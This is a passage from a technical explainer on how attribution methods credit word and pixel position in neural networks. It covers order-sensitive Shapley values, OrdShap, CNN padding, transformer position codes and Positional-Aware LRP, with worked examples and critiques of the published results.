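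Other researchers had produced two repaired versions of the model. One was trained further on sentences paired with inverted copies of themselves, and scored 67% on all of HANS. The other was trained further on examples that a bag-of-words model could not learn, and scored 72%. Lu and Datta explained both models' predictions on sentence pairs in which the two nouns swap places. Under ordinary Shapley values, the two models looked identical, as if both had overcome the problem.

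The order-sensitive values, however, showed that in the model trained on inverted sentences, the shared words no longer favoured "follows", but the order features had the same small effect as before the repair. In the model trained on bag-of-words failures, their effect had almost doubled. This suggested that the first model had merely learned not to rely on shared words. If so, it should also wrongly reject pairs in which the second sentence is an exact copy of the first and therefore follows from it. Lu and Datta built a new set of such pairs to test this. The original model was right on 100% of them, the one trained on bag-of-words failures on 94%, and the one trained on inverted sentences on only 64%.

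The new test is stronger evidence than the scores that inspired it. Averaged over all the HANS templates where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, the order-feature totals for the two repaired models differed only modestly (−0.58 and −0.69), so someone who saw only those totals could easily have missed the gap of 30 percentage points in accuracy.

A second experiment, on the sentiment of film reviews, concerned the word "not". Lu and Datta found that the order features scored high for "not bad" in all four models. They scored lower for "not good", and almost zero in BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. "Not" is itself associated with negative sentiment, so a model can classify "not good" correctly without using word order. To test this, Lu and Datta added phrases to the ends of positive sentences, as in "The movie is good not gonna lie". The accuracy of BERT and DistilBERT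 fell to 85%, while that of the other two models, RoBERTa and StructBERT, stayed at 100%. With a comma before the phrase, or with the phrase at the start of the sentence, every model scored at least 96%. BERT's predictions therefore depended on whether "not" was next to "good", but too little on which word came first.

### Agreement between subject and verb

The clearest example of a positional cause comes from grammar. Given a sentence such as "the surgeons that owe the chef ___ short", a model must rank "are" above "is". The correct choice depends on a relation between words, because the verb must agree with its subject, "surgeons", rather than the nearer noun, "chef". Lu and Datta compared sentences like this, which contain a subject relative clause, with sentences containing an object relative clause, such as "the surgeons that the chef owes ___ short".

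For the order feature of the subject ("surgeons"), they subtracted the relative score from the absolute score. A large difference suggests that the model relies on the subject's numbered place in the sentence. To test this, they put a single symbol, such as a full stop, in front of the sentence, which shifts every word by one place but keeps the words in the same order.

| Model | Subject clause: score difference | Accuracy without and with the symbol | Object clause: score difference | Accuracy without and with the symbol |
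|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.12 | 92%, 79% | 0.04 | 91%, 86% |
| BERT-Base | 0.11 | 99%, 94% | −0.03 | 93%, 93% |
| BERT-Large | 0.09 | 96%, 92% | −0.05 | 81%, 81% |
| RoBERTa | 0.09 | 72%, 64% | −0.04 | 71%, 71% |

Adding the symbol reduced accuracy more in the sentences where the scores suggested that the models relied on absolute position. A full stop at the start of a sentence is odd, but that alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the same symbols had little effect on sentences with object clauses. The models were still right most of the time after the shift, so position was only part of what they used. Without the symbol, all four models were at least as accurate on subject clauses as on object clauses, so accuracy on the original sentences did not reveal the problem.

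For the word "that", the occurrence feature got little credit and the order feature got a lot. The word doesn't indicate whether the subject is singular or plural, but its position marks where the clause begins.

These results date from 2022, and BERT and its relatives are tiny compared with the language models of late 2026. The results show what the method can uncover, but they are poor evidence about whether current models make the same mistakes. Some later work studies pairs of inputs instead of positions. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) measures how much two inputs influence the output together, beyond the sum of their separate effects.

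### OrdShap: a score for every position

Order-sensitive Shapley values give credit to a word for being where it is. They don't show what would happen if it were in, say, seventh place. Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, calculate a score for each feature in each possible position. They describe their method as the first to disentangle the effects of a feature's value and its position, although Lu and Datta had separated occurrence from order three years earlier. "Value" here means what the feature is, such as which word or which medical test. (PoSHAP, an earlier method, averages ordinary SHAP scores by position over a whole test set, so it describes a dataset and not a single decision.)

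For an input with $d$ features, the result is a table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. The entry for feature $i$ and position $\ell$ is

$$\gamma_{i,\ell} = \sum_{S \ni i} \; \sum_{\sigma:\, i \text{ at } \ell} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(d-|S|)!}{(d-1)!\,d!} \, \big[ v(S,\sigma) - v(S \setminus \{i\},\sigma) \big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is an ordering of all the features that puts $i$ in position $\ell$, and $v(S, \sigma)$ is the output after rearranging the input in that order and masking everything outside $S$. The entry is feature $i$'s ordinary Shapley value, averaged over all orderings in which it sits at $\ell$. Feature $i$'s value score is the mean of its row, and its position score is the slope of the straight line that best fits the row. A positive slope means the feature adds more to the output when it comes later.

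Hill and colleagues illustrate this with a game. Someone draws six items in the order hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise. A pair of gloves would be worth 2 after the bag, but two right gloves don't make a pair. All the hats come before the bag, so the payoff is 0. Hiding items doesn't change the payoff, so every ordinary Shapley value is also 0.

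The OrdShap table can be worked out by hand. Whenever a hat comes after the bag, the pair contributes 3. Both are necessary, so the Shapley formula gives each 1.5. If a hat is in position $\ell$, the bag is equally likely to be in any of the other five positions, and $\ell - 1$ of those come earlier. The hat's score is therefore $1.5 \times (\ell-1)/5 = 0.3(\ell-1)$. If the bag is in position $\ell$, each of the three hats comes later with probability $(6-\ell)/5$, so the bag's score is $3 \times 1.5 \times (6-\ell)/5 = 0.9(6-\ell)$.

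| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean (value score) | Slope (position score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hats are more valuable in later positions, and the bag is more valuable in earlier ones. The paper describes the hats correctly, but in one sentence it mistakenly gives them the bag's strongly negative slope.

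The value scores add up to $3 \times 0.75 + 2.25 = 4.5$, which is the average payoff over all orderings. Order-sensitive Shapley values would have to add up to this ordering's actual payoff, which is 0. The items would get positive scores for being there, and their positions would together get a negative score that cancels the positive ones.

The game also exposes a weakness of OrdShap. Order affects the payoff only through whether a hat comes after the bag, so the cause is purely relational. Yet the table gives hats and bag a strong "position" effect. A different game could add $0.3(\ell-1)$ to the payoff for every hat in position $\ell$ and $0.9(6-\ell)$ for a bag in position $\ell$, regardless of the other items. The cause would then be purely positional, but the OrdShap table would be exactly the same. The payoffs for the original order would differ (0 in the first game, 2.7 in the second),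 but the table doesn't contain them. OrdShap can therefore detect that order matters, but not whether the model uses positions or relations. It has no counterpart to the comparison of absolute and relative shuffling.

The slope loses more information. A feature that matters only in the middle of a sequence can have a slope of zero, and its effect would be visible only in the full row.

### OrdShap on hospital records

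The main application is to intensive-care records, which represent each patient's stay as a sequence of tests, medicines and infusions. Hill and colleagues trained small BERT models to predict whether a patient would die and whether the stay would last at least three days. For one patient, the model predicted a stay of less than three days, but reordering the record often changed the prediction to three days or more.

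KernelSHAP, the standard sampling version of SHAP, gave a high score to this patient's bedside glucose test. OrdShap attributed the test's influence mainly to its position. The later the test came, the more the model favoured a long stay. Hill and colleagues find this plausible because the test is so common that its presence reveals little about a patient. Potassium chloride, a treatment for a fairly minor deficiency, had a high value score in favour of a short stay and only a small position effect. These interpretations are reasonable, but nobody knows the correct explanation for this patient, and the glucose test's position could matter because of what came before it.

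For a more systematic test, Hill and colleagues moved features to the start or end of the sequence according to the sign of their position scores. If the scores are right, this should raise the probability of the model's original prediction. They did the same with scores from five other attribution methods and with random numbers, on the two hospital datasets and on IMDB film reviews. The numbers below are areas under a curve of this probability as more features are moved.

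| Task | OrdShap | Best of the other methods | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay, eICU | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| Death, eICU | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| Length of stay, MIMIC-III | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| Death, MIMIC-III | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Sentiment, IMDB | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

OrdShap's position scores clearly contain information about order, especially on the eICU data. Its advantage over the other methods means less, because none of them was designed to indicate which way to move a feature, and most did little better than random numbers. On IMDB, the features were whole sentences, and their order barely affected DistilBERT's predictions.

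The evidence for the value scores is weaker. In one test, Hill and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring features, shuffled them, and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. OrdShap came first on all five tasks, but its leads of 0.001 to 0.007 were smaller than the standard errors of about 0.01. In a synthetic test with seven types of token, OrdShap separated all seven by value and position, while the older methods could not. But each token's contribution depended only on its own type and place, so this test couldn't show whether OrdShap confuses a token's position with its relation to other tokens.

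Computing the table exactly would require evaluating every subset and every ordering, so Hill and colleagues estimate it from samples. On the MIMIC-III length-of-stay task, KernelSHAP took 0.68 seconds per patient. A fast version of OrdShap that estimates only the two summaries took 27 seconds, and the full table took 1,369 seconds, or almost 23 minutes.

### Are shuffled inputs a fair test?

Both methods run the model on inputs that nobody would write. A shuffled sentence is usually nonsense, and a shuffled hospital record may put a treatment before the test that prompted it. If the output changes, the cause may be the unusual input rather than the loss of one particular relation.

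Lu and Datta accept that their sentences are unnatural. They distinguish explaining the data, which requires realistic inputs, from explaining the model, which requires separating features that normally occur together. If "surgeons" is always the second word in the test sentences, those sentences can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Ordinary masking also produces unnatural inputs, such as sentences with half their words missing.

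This defence is reasonable, but Lu and Datta themselves analyse an extreme case that shows its limits. In it, a model gives a constant, neutral output for every sentence with even one word out of place. Its order features would all get equal scores, and in a long sentence those scores would make up nearly all the credit. They would correctly show that the model needs the original order, but not which words' positions determine its answer on ordinary sentences. The trained models were far from this extreme, and their order features scored higher on grammar than on sentiment or inference.

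The objection doesn't apply to the duplicate detectors, because any sequence of symbols is a normal input for them. It matters more for real language, so the follow-up tests are valuable. A person might write "The movie is good not gonna lie", and a sentence paired with its own copy is grammatical. Hill and colleagues have no comparable check for the glucose test. They do describe an extension of OrdShap that treats events within a hospital visit as unordered and uses the actual times between visits, which would rule out some meaningless rearrangements.

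### Position bias in attribution methods

A heatmap can also suggest a positional cause where there is none, because attribution methods themselves can favour certain positions. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for this bias in data where position carries no information. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on random sequences (of full stops and commas, for example) with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and the models performed at chance level.

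Kamp and colleagues then applied six attribution methods to the test sequences, over ten training runs, and recorded which position got the highest score in each sequence. Without any bias, each of the 20 positions should come first about equally often. They measured the departure from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Plain gradients were the most biased in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, with distances of up to 0.66. With ModernBERT on full stops and commas, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Distances ranged from 0.04 to 0.23 for integrated gradients and from 0.10 to 0.26 for a version of SHAP.

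Some of this bias could come from the models rather than the attribution methods. Even a network trained on random labels computes some function of its input, and the first token may really have more influence on the output. Kamp and colleagues argue that a bias in the model alone would appear in every method, but the methods disagreed. This is only partly convincing, because a gradient and a masking score measure different things and could disagree about a model without either being wrong. Either way, a high score on the first token doesn't mean that the model has learned a meaningful rule about the first position.

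They also tried real sentences. Each input contained three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the models had to decide which. Every set of three appeared in all six orders, so the strongest clue was in each place equally often. Both models solved the task almost perfectly. BERT's highest scores still fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially when the text had no causal language. ModernBERT was less biased overall, but its measured bias depended on the method. On the causal texts, it was 0.11 with SHAP and 0.01 with LIME.

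Two common checks on attribution would not have caught the problem. They measure how much the prediction changes when only the top-scoring token is kept, and when that token is removed. On the random data, both changes were close to zero for every method, including the heavily biased gradients.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) instead concludes that such patterns reflect the structure of the model and not the content of the text. It uses layer conductance, a gradient-based method, to measure how much each position contributes inside language models, and finds that the resulting profiles stay stable across texts, even when the words are scrambled. This stability makes content an unlikely explanation, but a bias in the attribution method would also survive scrambling, so stability can't show on its own that the pattern comes from the model. Lu and Datta's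 test with an extra full stop avoids this ambiguity because its evidence is a change in the model's answers after every word has moved by one place.

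## How position enters a network, and whether attribution can follow it

If a model's answers change when every word moves by one place, it must have a source of information about position. In an image classifier built from convolutions, that source is not obvious. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and uses the same weights everywhere. The filter's response should therefore depend on the pixels beneath it, but not on where they are in the image. For example, a filter that detects vertical edges responds to an edge in the left half of a photograph exactly as it would in the right half.

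### Zeros around the border

The border is an exception. A filter three pixels wide needs a neighbour on each side, and a pixel at the edge of the image lacks one. Most networks fill the gap by surrounding the image, and the output of each later layer, with zeros. This is zero padding. Take a uniform row of seven pixels and a filter that adds each cell to its two neighbours:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
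|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one layer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After two layers | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| After three layers | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

The input is the same everywhere, but after three layers each cell's value shows its distance from the nearest edge. This filter can't distinguish left from right because it is symmetric. A filter that copies the left neighbour would distinguish them, because it outputs 0 in the first cell and 1 in all the others.

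In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and trained one small convolutional layer to turn their internal features into a map that brightens steadily from left to right. The target map was the same for every photograph, so recognising the objects didn't help. On new photographs, the rank correlation between the output and the target was 0.93 for ResNet and 0.74 for VGG, compared with 0.01 when the layer worked directly from the pixels. ResNet's features contained position information even for completely black images, where the correlation was 0.99.

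Position was easier to read from VGG's deeper layers. The correlation was 0.10 for the first of its five blocks and 0.66 for the last, as we would expect if the border signal spreads inwards layer by layer. Removing the padding from VGG lowered the correlation for the whole network from 0.74 to 0.38. Islam and colleagues did not retrain the network after this change, so removing the padding could have damaged its features in other ways. They also trained networks from scratch to label every pixel of a photograph. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without.

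That comparison is flawed because, without padding, each layer's output is smaller than its input, so the network loses resolution as well as position. In the group's next paper, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) pasted small pictures onto a larger black canvas and trained networks to label the pixels. The overlap score was 64.1 with padding and 9.2 without. Without padding, it rose to 61.9 when they enlarged the shrunken feature maps to their usual size, so much of the earlier gap may have come from lost resolution. On a white canvas, a larger difference remained, with scores of 58.6 with padding and 49.2 without.

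The paper also compares several kinds of padding in a small five-layer network. The read-out correlation was 0.41 with zeros, 0.30 with values copied from the opposite side of the image, 0.21 with mirrored values and 0.20 with no padding. Zeros carry more information about position than copied or mirrored pixels, probably because they contrast more with the image.

A black background can have the same effect as padding. When Islam and colleagues placed pictures at different positions on a 13-by-13 grid, a network without padding classified 78.8% of them correctly on a black canvas and 24.9% on a white one. With zero padding, the canvas colour hardly mattered. This suggests another problem with masking, which often blacks out part of an image. The black patch may introduce a signal that the network otherwise gets from the border.

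### Position after pooling

Many classifiers end with global average pooling, which averages each channel (the output of one filter) over the whole image and leaves a single number per channel. Information about position can survive this step, because a channel that responds only to things in the top-left corner still has a high average when something is there.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, trained networks to report which cell of a grid contained a picture. With 49 cells, the networks were right 100% of the time after pooling, but a version that randomly shuffled the channels after pooling reached only 21.4%. Shuffling did much less harm to object recognition, where accuracy fell from 82.1% to 69.9%. The networks therefore encoded position largely in the order of the channels. Because they had been trained to find locations on a black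 canvas, the experiment shows that position can survive pooling, but not that an ordinary classifier uses it.

Moving the image gives more direct evidence about ordinary classifiers. In the same paper, random shifts of up to eight pixels left ResNet-18's prediction unchanged for 89.5% of ImageNet photographs but only 70.1% of the much smaller CIFAR-100 pictures. Padding could explain the changes, but so could the pixels these networks skip when they reduce an image's resolution.

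Attribution struggles with position because no input pixel carries the border signal. Suppose a unit detects an object in the first cell by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + e_1 - 1)$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the object is there and $e_1$ is a signal from the border that is 1 in the first cell and 0 in all others. The unit outputs 1 for an object in the first cell, and its copies elsewhere output 0. Masking and gradient times input both give the object's pixel a score of 1. The border signal contributed just as much, because the output would be 0 without it, but it gets no score because it isn't an input feature. Comparing the image with a black baseline doesn't help, because both have the same padding and any effect of the border alone cancels out. Even if the padding cells were included as features, gradient times input would give them a score of zero because their values are zero.

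### Position codes in transformers

Transformers have a more explicit signal, which ought to make position easier to credit. In each attention layer, every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key is their attention score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and each token then receives a weighted average of the values. Nothing in this calculation depends on the order of the tokens, except that many language models prevent tokens from attending to later ones. Designers therefore add a position code in one of several ways:

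- Learned codes are vectors, one for each place in the sequence, that the model acquires in training and adds to the token embeddings. GPT-2 uses them.
- Sinusoidal codes are also added to the embeddings, but a formula fixes them. For place $i$ and an embedding of length $D$, coordinates $2m$ and $2m+1$ are the sine and cosine of $i/10000^{2m/D}$.
- Relative biases leave the tokens alone and add a number to each attention score that depends on the distance between the two tokens. In one version, ALiBi, this number is proportional to the distance.
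- Rotary codes, which LLaMA and many other recent language models use, rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its place.

When the code is added to the embedding, the attention score splits neatly. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, $p_i$ its position code, and $M$ the product of the query and key weights. As Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, set out, the first layer's score is, up to a constant factor,

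$$(e_i + p_i)^\top M (e_j + p_j) = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j$$

The $e_i^\top M e_j$ term depends only on content, the $p_i^\top M p_j$ term depends only on position, and the two middle terms depend on both. A model can rely almost entirely on the positional term. *InfoFlow* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer trained to add up the first three of ten random vectors. It learned to attend to the first three positions regardless of which vectors they held. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that the key derived from the first position code points in nearly the same direction as a constant part of the model's queries. The first token therefore gets a higher attention score because of its position, whatever the token is.

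### A rotary example

Rotary codes don't split in this way. In the simplest case, queries and keys have two coordinates and turn by an angle $\theta$ per place. The score between a query $q$ at place $i$ and a key $k$ at place $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = q^\top R\big((j-i)\theta\big)\, k$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the matrix that rotates a vector by the angle $\alpha$. Only the distance $j - i$ matters, so moving both tokens ten places along doesn't change the score.

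Let $q$ and $k$ both be $(1, 0)$, so that their content matches perfectly, and let the rotation be 30 degrees per step. The score is then $\cos(30^\circ \times d)$, which changes only with the distance $d$ between the tokens. It is 1 when the tokens are in the same place, 0.87 at one step, 0.5 at two, 0 at three, where the vectors are at right angles, and −1 at six.

Real models use many pairs of coordinates that turn at different speeds. The fastest pair usually turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest hardly turns at all. The total score can therefore depend on distance in a much more complicated way than a single cosine does. But in every pair, as *Momentum Attention* (2026) points out, position modulates the similarity of the content instead of adding to it. To ask how much of the zero at three steps came from content and how much from position, we first have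 to decide how to split credit between the factors of a product.

### Positional-Aware LRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation has to decide how to divide relevance among the inputs of each operation. *AttnLRP*, a 2024 method, provides rules for attention layers. When two input-dependent quantities are multiplied, it gives each half of the relevance. It assigns the final scores only to the token embeddings. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this omits part of the explanation and proposes Positional-Aware LRP to recover it.

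They redefine the input. Instead of a list of embeddings, it becomes a list of pairs, each with a token's embedding and its position codes, one code for every layer that uses one:

$$\big(E_i,\ (P_{i,1}, \dots, P_{i,K})\big)$$

For codes added to the embeddings there is just one code per token. The first layer receives $z_i = E_i + P_i$, and its relevance is divided in proportion to the two parts, coordinate by coordinate:

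$$\mathcal{R}(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}\,\mathcal{R}(z_i)$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a coordinate has $E = 3$, $P = 1$ and a relevance of 8, the token gets 6 and the position gets 2. The shares are less intuitive when the parts have opposite signs. With $E = 3$, $P = -2$ and the same relevance, the token gets 24 and the position gets −16.

For rotary codes, Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation matrix itself as an input. AttnLRP already gives a relevance to each rotated query $\tilde{Q}_i$ and rotated key $\tilde{K}_i$, and half of each now goes to the rotation that produced it:

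$$\mathcal{R}(R_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{R}(\tilde{Q}_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{R}(\tilde{K}_i)$$

Every layer applies its own rotation, so the method collects positional relevance separately in each one. It then discards the negative values and adds the positive ones to the token's positive content relevance, which gives one score per token. Without the separate collection, one measure of accuracy for LLaMA-2 on film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759.

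### Conservation and faithfulness

The first of the three lemmas that support the method concerns position codes that are added to token embeddings. If the relevance of $z_i$ is split between the token and its position, leaving out the position's share means that the reported scores no longer sum to the output. This is only an accounting problem, but the missing share can be substantial. In three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, position received between 9% and 22% of the relevance.

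According to the second lemma, the rotary rules conserve relevance. The proof assumes that the underlying method already conserves it and shows that the new rules only redirect part of the total. Later measurements cast doubt on this assumption. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, found that AttnLRP's rule for softmax retained only 0.29 of the relevance in tests on vision transformers. In any case, the map that Positional-Aware LRP displays doesn't conserve relevance, because it leaves out all the negative values.

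The third lemma states that existing rules can give unfaithful explanations when position matters. Its proof, in an appendix, is an example with two tokens and ALiBi:

1. The query and key weights are all zero, so the content of the tokens has no effect on the attention scores. Only the distance counts, and it gives the second token a score of 1 for attending to the first and 0 for attending to itself.
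2. The value weights are zero too, but every value includes the same nonzero constant $b$. The example uses the scores directly as attention weights, so the second token's output is $b$.
3. Standard LRP sends relevance back through the values, where the weights are zero and the constant absorbs it, and through the queries and keys, where the weights are also zero. Both tokens get a score of 0.

The output depends on position, but the attribution map is blank. A score of 0 is correct for the tokens' content, but the map still fails because it omits the distance.

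The method's rule for ALiBi produces relevance scores that depend on absolute position, even though ALiBi uses only the distance between tokens. The rule splits the relevance $r$ of the distance $i - j$ between the two positions in proportion to $i$ and $-j$. (The paper prints the share for $j$ without the minus sign, but conservation requires it.) For positions 2 and 1, the shares are $2r$ and $-r$. If both tokens move ten places along, the distance and the attention score stay the same, but the shares become $12r$ and $-11r$. Bakish and colleagues' experiments use other position codes, so this problem doesn't affect their results.

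### Results on text and images

Bakish and colleagues compared their method with AttnLRP by adding the highest-scoring tokens first ("generation") or removing the lowest-scoring tokens first ("pruning"). They also tested a map made only of positional relevance. The table gives the error in the model's output during the generation test; lower error is better.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | Both combined |
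|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, film reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| LLaMA-2 7B in reduced precision, film reviews | 11.35 | 10.73 | 10.14 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, multiple-choice questions | 66.40 | 61.01 | 61.29 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, next-word prediction | 41.70 | 40.54 | 40.47 |

The combined map and the position-only map both beat AttnLRP on every task. The paper's text gives the combined map's improvement on Tiny-LLaMA as 51%, but that is the figure for the position-only map. The combined map's improvement was 39%. The advantage was smaller on a second measure, the area under the model's activation curve. The combined map led AttnLRP by 0.003 to 0.017, and the position-only map was worse than AttnLRP on four of the five tasks. In the pruning test on Tiny-LLaMA, the combined map's error was slightly higher than AttnLRP's (4.08 versus 4.03).

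On images, they tested the three DeiT models. When they masked the least relevant patches first, the combined map preserved the predicted class better, by about 4 points on average. When they masked the most relevant patches first, which should change the prediction quickly, the combined map did worse in three of six comparisons. They also measured how well the maps separated objects from backgrounds. Overlap with the true object rose from 50.1% to 51.4% for the largest model and from 52.9% to 55.9% for the smallest. They show examples of the position-only maps but give no numbers. In these examples, the relevance covers more of the object, while AttnLRP concentrates on a few patches.

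### Does positional relevance measure the effect of position?

Despite its name, the position-only map reflects content as well as position. A rotation depends only on a token's place, but its relevance comes from the rotated query and key, which also depend on the word and its context. The map can therefore pick out important words even in a text where their order is irrelevant, so its strong results do not necessarily show that position has a large influence on these models.

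The rotary example makes the difference clearer. Suppose the output to be explained is just the score between one query and one key. The rotated query and the rotated key each get half of the score, and each passes half of its share to its rotation. Position therefore always gets half of the total. We can compare this with the actual effect of distance, which is the score minus what it would be if the tokens were in the same place:

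| Distance in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Relevance given to the rotations | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effect of the distance on the score | 0 | −0.13 | −0.50 | −1 |

Under this rule, position gets the most credit when the rotation has no effect, and none when the rotation has turned a perfect match into a score of zero. This is because the rule implicitly compares the rotation with a matrix of zeros, while the natural comparison is with no rotation. A full network combines many such scores through softmax, so its attribution map need not be wrong in the same way. But the rule still gives position half of each product by convention, without measuring position's effect.

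Nishankar and colleagues use a different convention in HiLRP, their method for vision transformers of many designs. It treats rotary and relative codes as fixed linear operations, which pass all their relevance on to the content. By default, it also treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the values, not the queries and keys. In their tests this retained 0.82 of the relevance, far more than AttnLRP's softmax rule did, but it also blocks the path through which Positional-Aware LRP credits rotary codes. Both conventions are internally consistent, yet for the same rotation Positional-Aware LRP gives position half of the credit and HiLRP gives it none.

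Even if the method divided relevance correctly between content and position, the final map would hide the division because it shows only their sum for each token. A score of 5 could be 4 for content and 1 for position, or the reverse. Displaying the two parts separately would be easy and more informative. But a rotary code affects the model only through the distance between two tokens, and the method gives each token a single positional total, so the reader still couldn't tell which other word a highly relevant distance was measured from.

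The evaluation can't settle these questions. Perturbation tests mask tokens, so they show whether the map ranks tokens well but not why the tokens matter, as with the four-cell row. Comparing the map with an object's outline is no better. A classifier might use only a dog's ear, and then a map that covered the whole dog would score higher than an accurate one.

Nishankar and colleagues give further reasons for caution. They found that on photographs with large, central objects, a blurred spot placed in the middle of the frame without looking at the image beat every attribution method they tested, both on average precision and on overlap with the object. Faithfulness Correlation, a popular measure based on masking, couldn't distinguish good methods from bad ones. Its averages for 118 combinations of model and method ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, while scores for individual images typically varied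 by 0.23. Bakish and colleagues used a different masking measure and a different set of outlined objects, so their gains may be real. A stronger test would use models with known positional rules, such as Lu and Datta's duplicate detectors. Lu and Datta found that integrated gradients failed to credit position embeddings in those models.

### Changing the position code directly

Researchers can change position codes without changing the content, because the codes are separate from the pixels or words. Shi and colleagues cut two overlapping crops from the same photograph, so the shared region had identical pixels in both but different position codes. They then compared the features that 13 vision transformers produced for matching patches. With an offset of three patches, the average cosine similarity was 0.74 for the original ViT, 0.53 for DINOv2, and almost exactly 1 for BEiT, which uses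 relative codes.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the differences must come from the position codes, since the pixels are the same. But the surrounding pixels could also contribute, because each patch attends to the rest of its crop, and the crops differ outside the shared region. More convincingly, they then gave matching patches the same position codes without changing either crop. For the offset of three, similarity rose in 12 of the 13 models, from 0.74 to 0.93 in ViT but only from 0.53 to 0.58 in DINOv2. In SigLIP2 it fell from 0.69 to 0.62. So in most of these models, position codes affect the features of identical pixels, by amounts that vary widely. The experiment measures internal features, so it doesn't show how often a final answer would change.

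Researchers can also separate position from content inside a single attention head, one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates a head's attention pattern as a positional factor times a content factor, and keeps both instead of adding them into one score. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) intervenes on a head that helps a transformer match brackets, in which rotary codes affect only 64 of the 256 query and key coordinates. The head gave its highest attention to the matching opening bracket in 17.6% of cases. When attention was recomputed from the unrotated coordinates alone, this fell to 15.3%, and from the rotated ones alone, to 0.04%.

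The intervention replaced the key at the matching bracket with a key from the same position in another sequence, where the bracket was of a different type, so the content changed but the rotation did not. Over 6,212 such swaps, average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063. This is good evidence that the head's attention depends on the type of bracket and not just on position or distance. However, the content of a key this deep in the network can include information about order computed by earlier layers, such as how many brackets are still open.

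## Heatmaps and pair scores on questions about several objects

An attention head compares tokens two at a time, and the relation network, an older design, does the same with regions of an image. Researchers have used the relation network to test attribution on questions about several objects. *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a general module for reasoning about relations and tested it on tasks including CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Some CLEVR questions concern one object ("What is the color of the sphere?"), while others require a comparison ("Is the cube the same material as the cylinder?").

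The network works in three steps:

1. A small convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of cells. Each cell $o_i$ is a list of numbers that describes one region, with the cell's coordinates attached.
2. An LSTM turns the question into another list of numbers, $q$.
3. A small network $g$ processes every pair of cells together with the question. Its outputs are added up, and a final network $f$ turns the sum into an answer.

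$$\text{answer} = f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q)\Big)$$

The same $g$ handles every pair, so a comparison it learns in one part of the picture also works elsewhere. The relation network answered 95.5% of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people and 68.5% for the best earlier model trained only on pictures and questions. Santoro and colleagues also made a simpler dataset, Sort-of-CLEVR, in which each picture contains six shapes, each a square or circle of a different colour. On questions about relations, such as the shape of the object nearest the green one, the relation network scored above 94%. A similar network with ordinary layers in place of the pair module scored 63%. On questions about the nearest or farthest object, it scored only 52.3%, hardly better than guessing between a square and a circle.

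A network that processes pairs of objects doesn't have to compare the positions of the two objects. All three models of the four-cell row are relation networks in which $f$ leaves the sum unchanged. In the presence model, $g$ outputs 1 whenever one cell holds A and the other holds B. The order model also requires A's cell to be further left, and the place model accepts only cells 1 and 3. We therefore can't tell from the architecture which cause is at work. A pixel heatmap also omits the coordinates, because they enter the network after the convolutions and not through the pixels.

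### CLEVR-XAI

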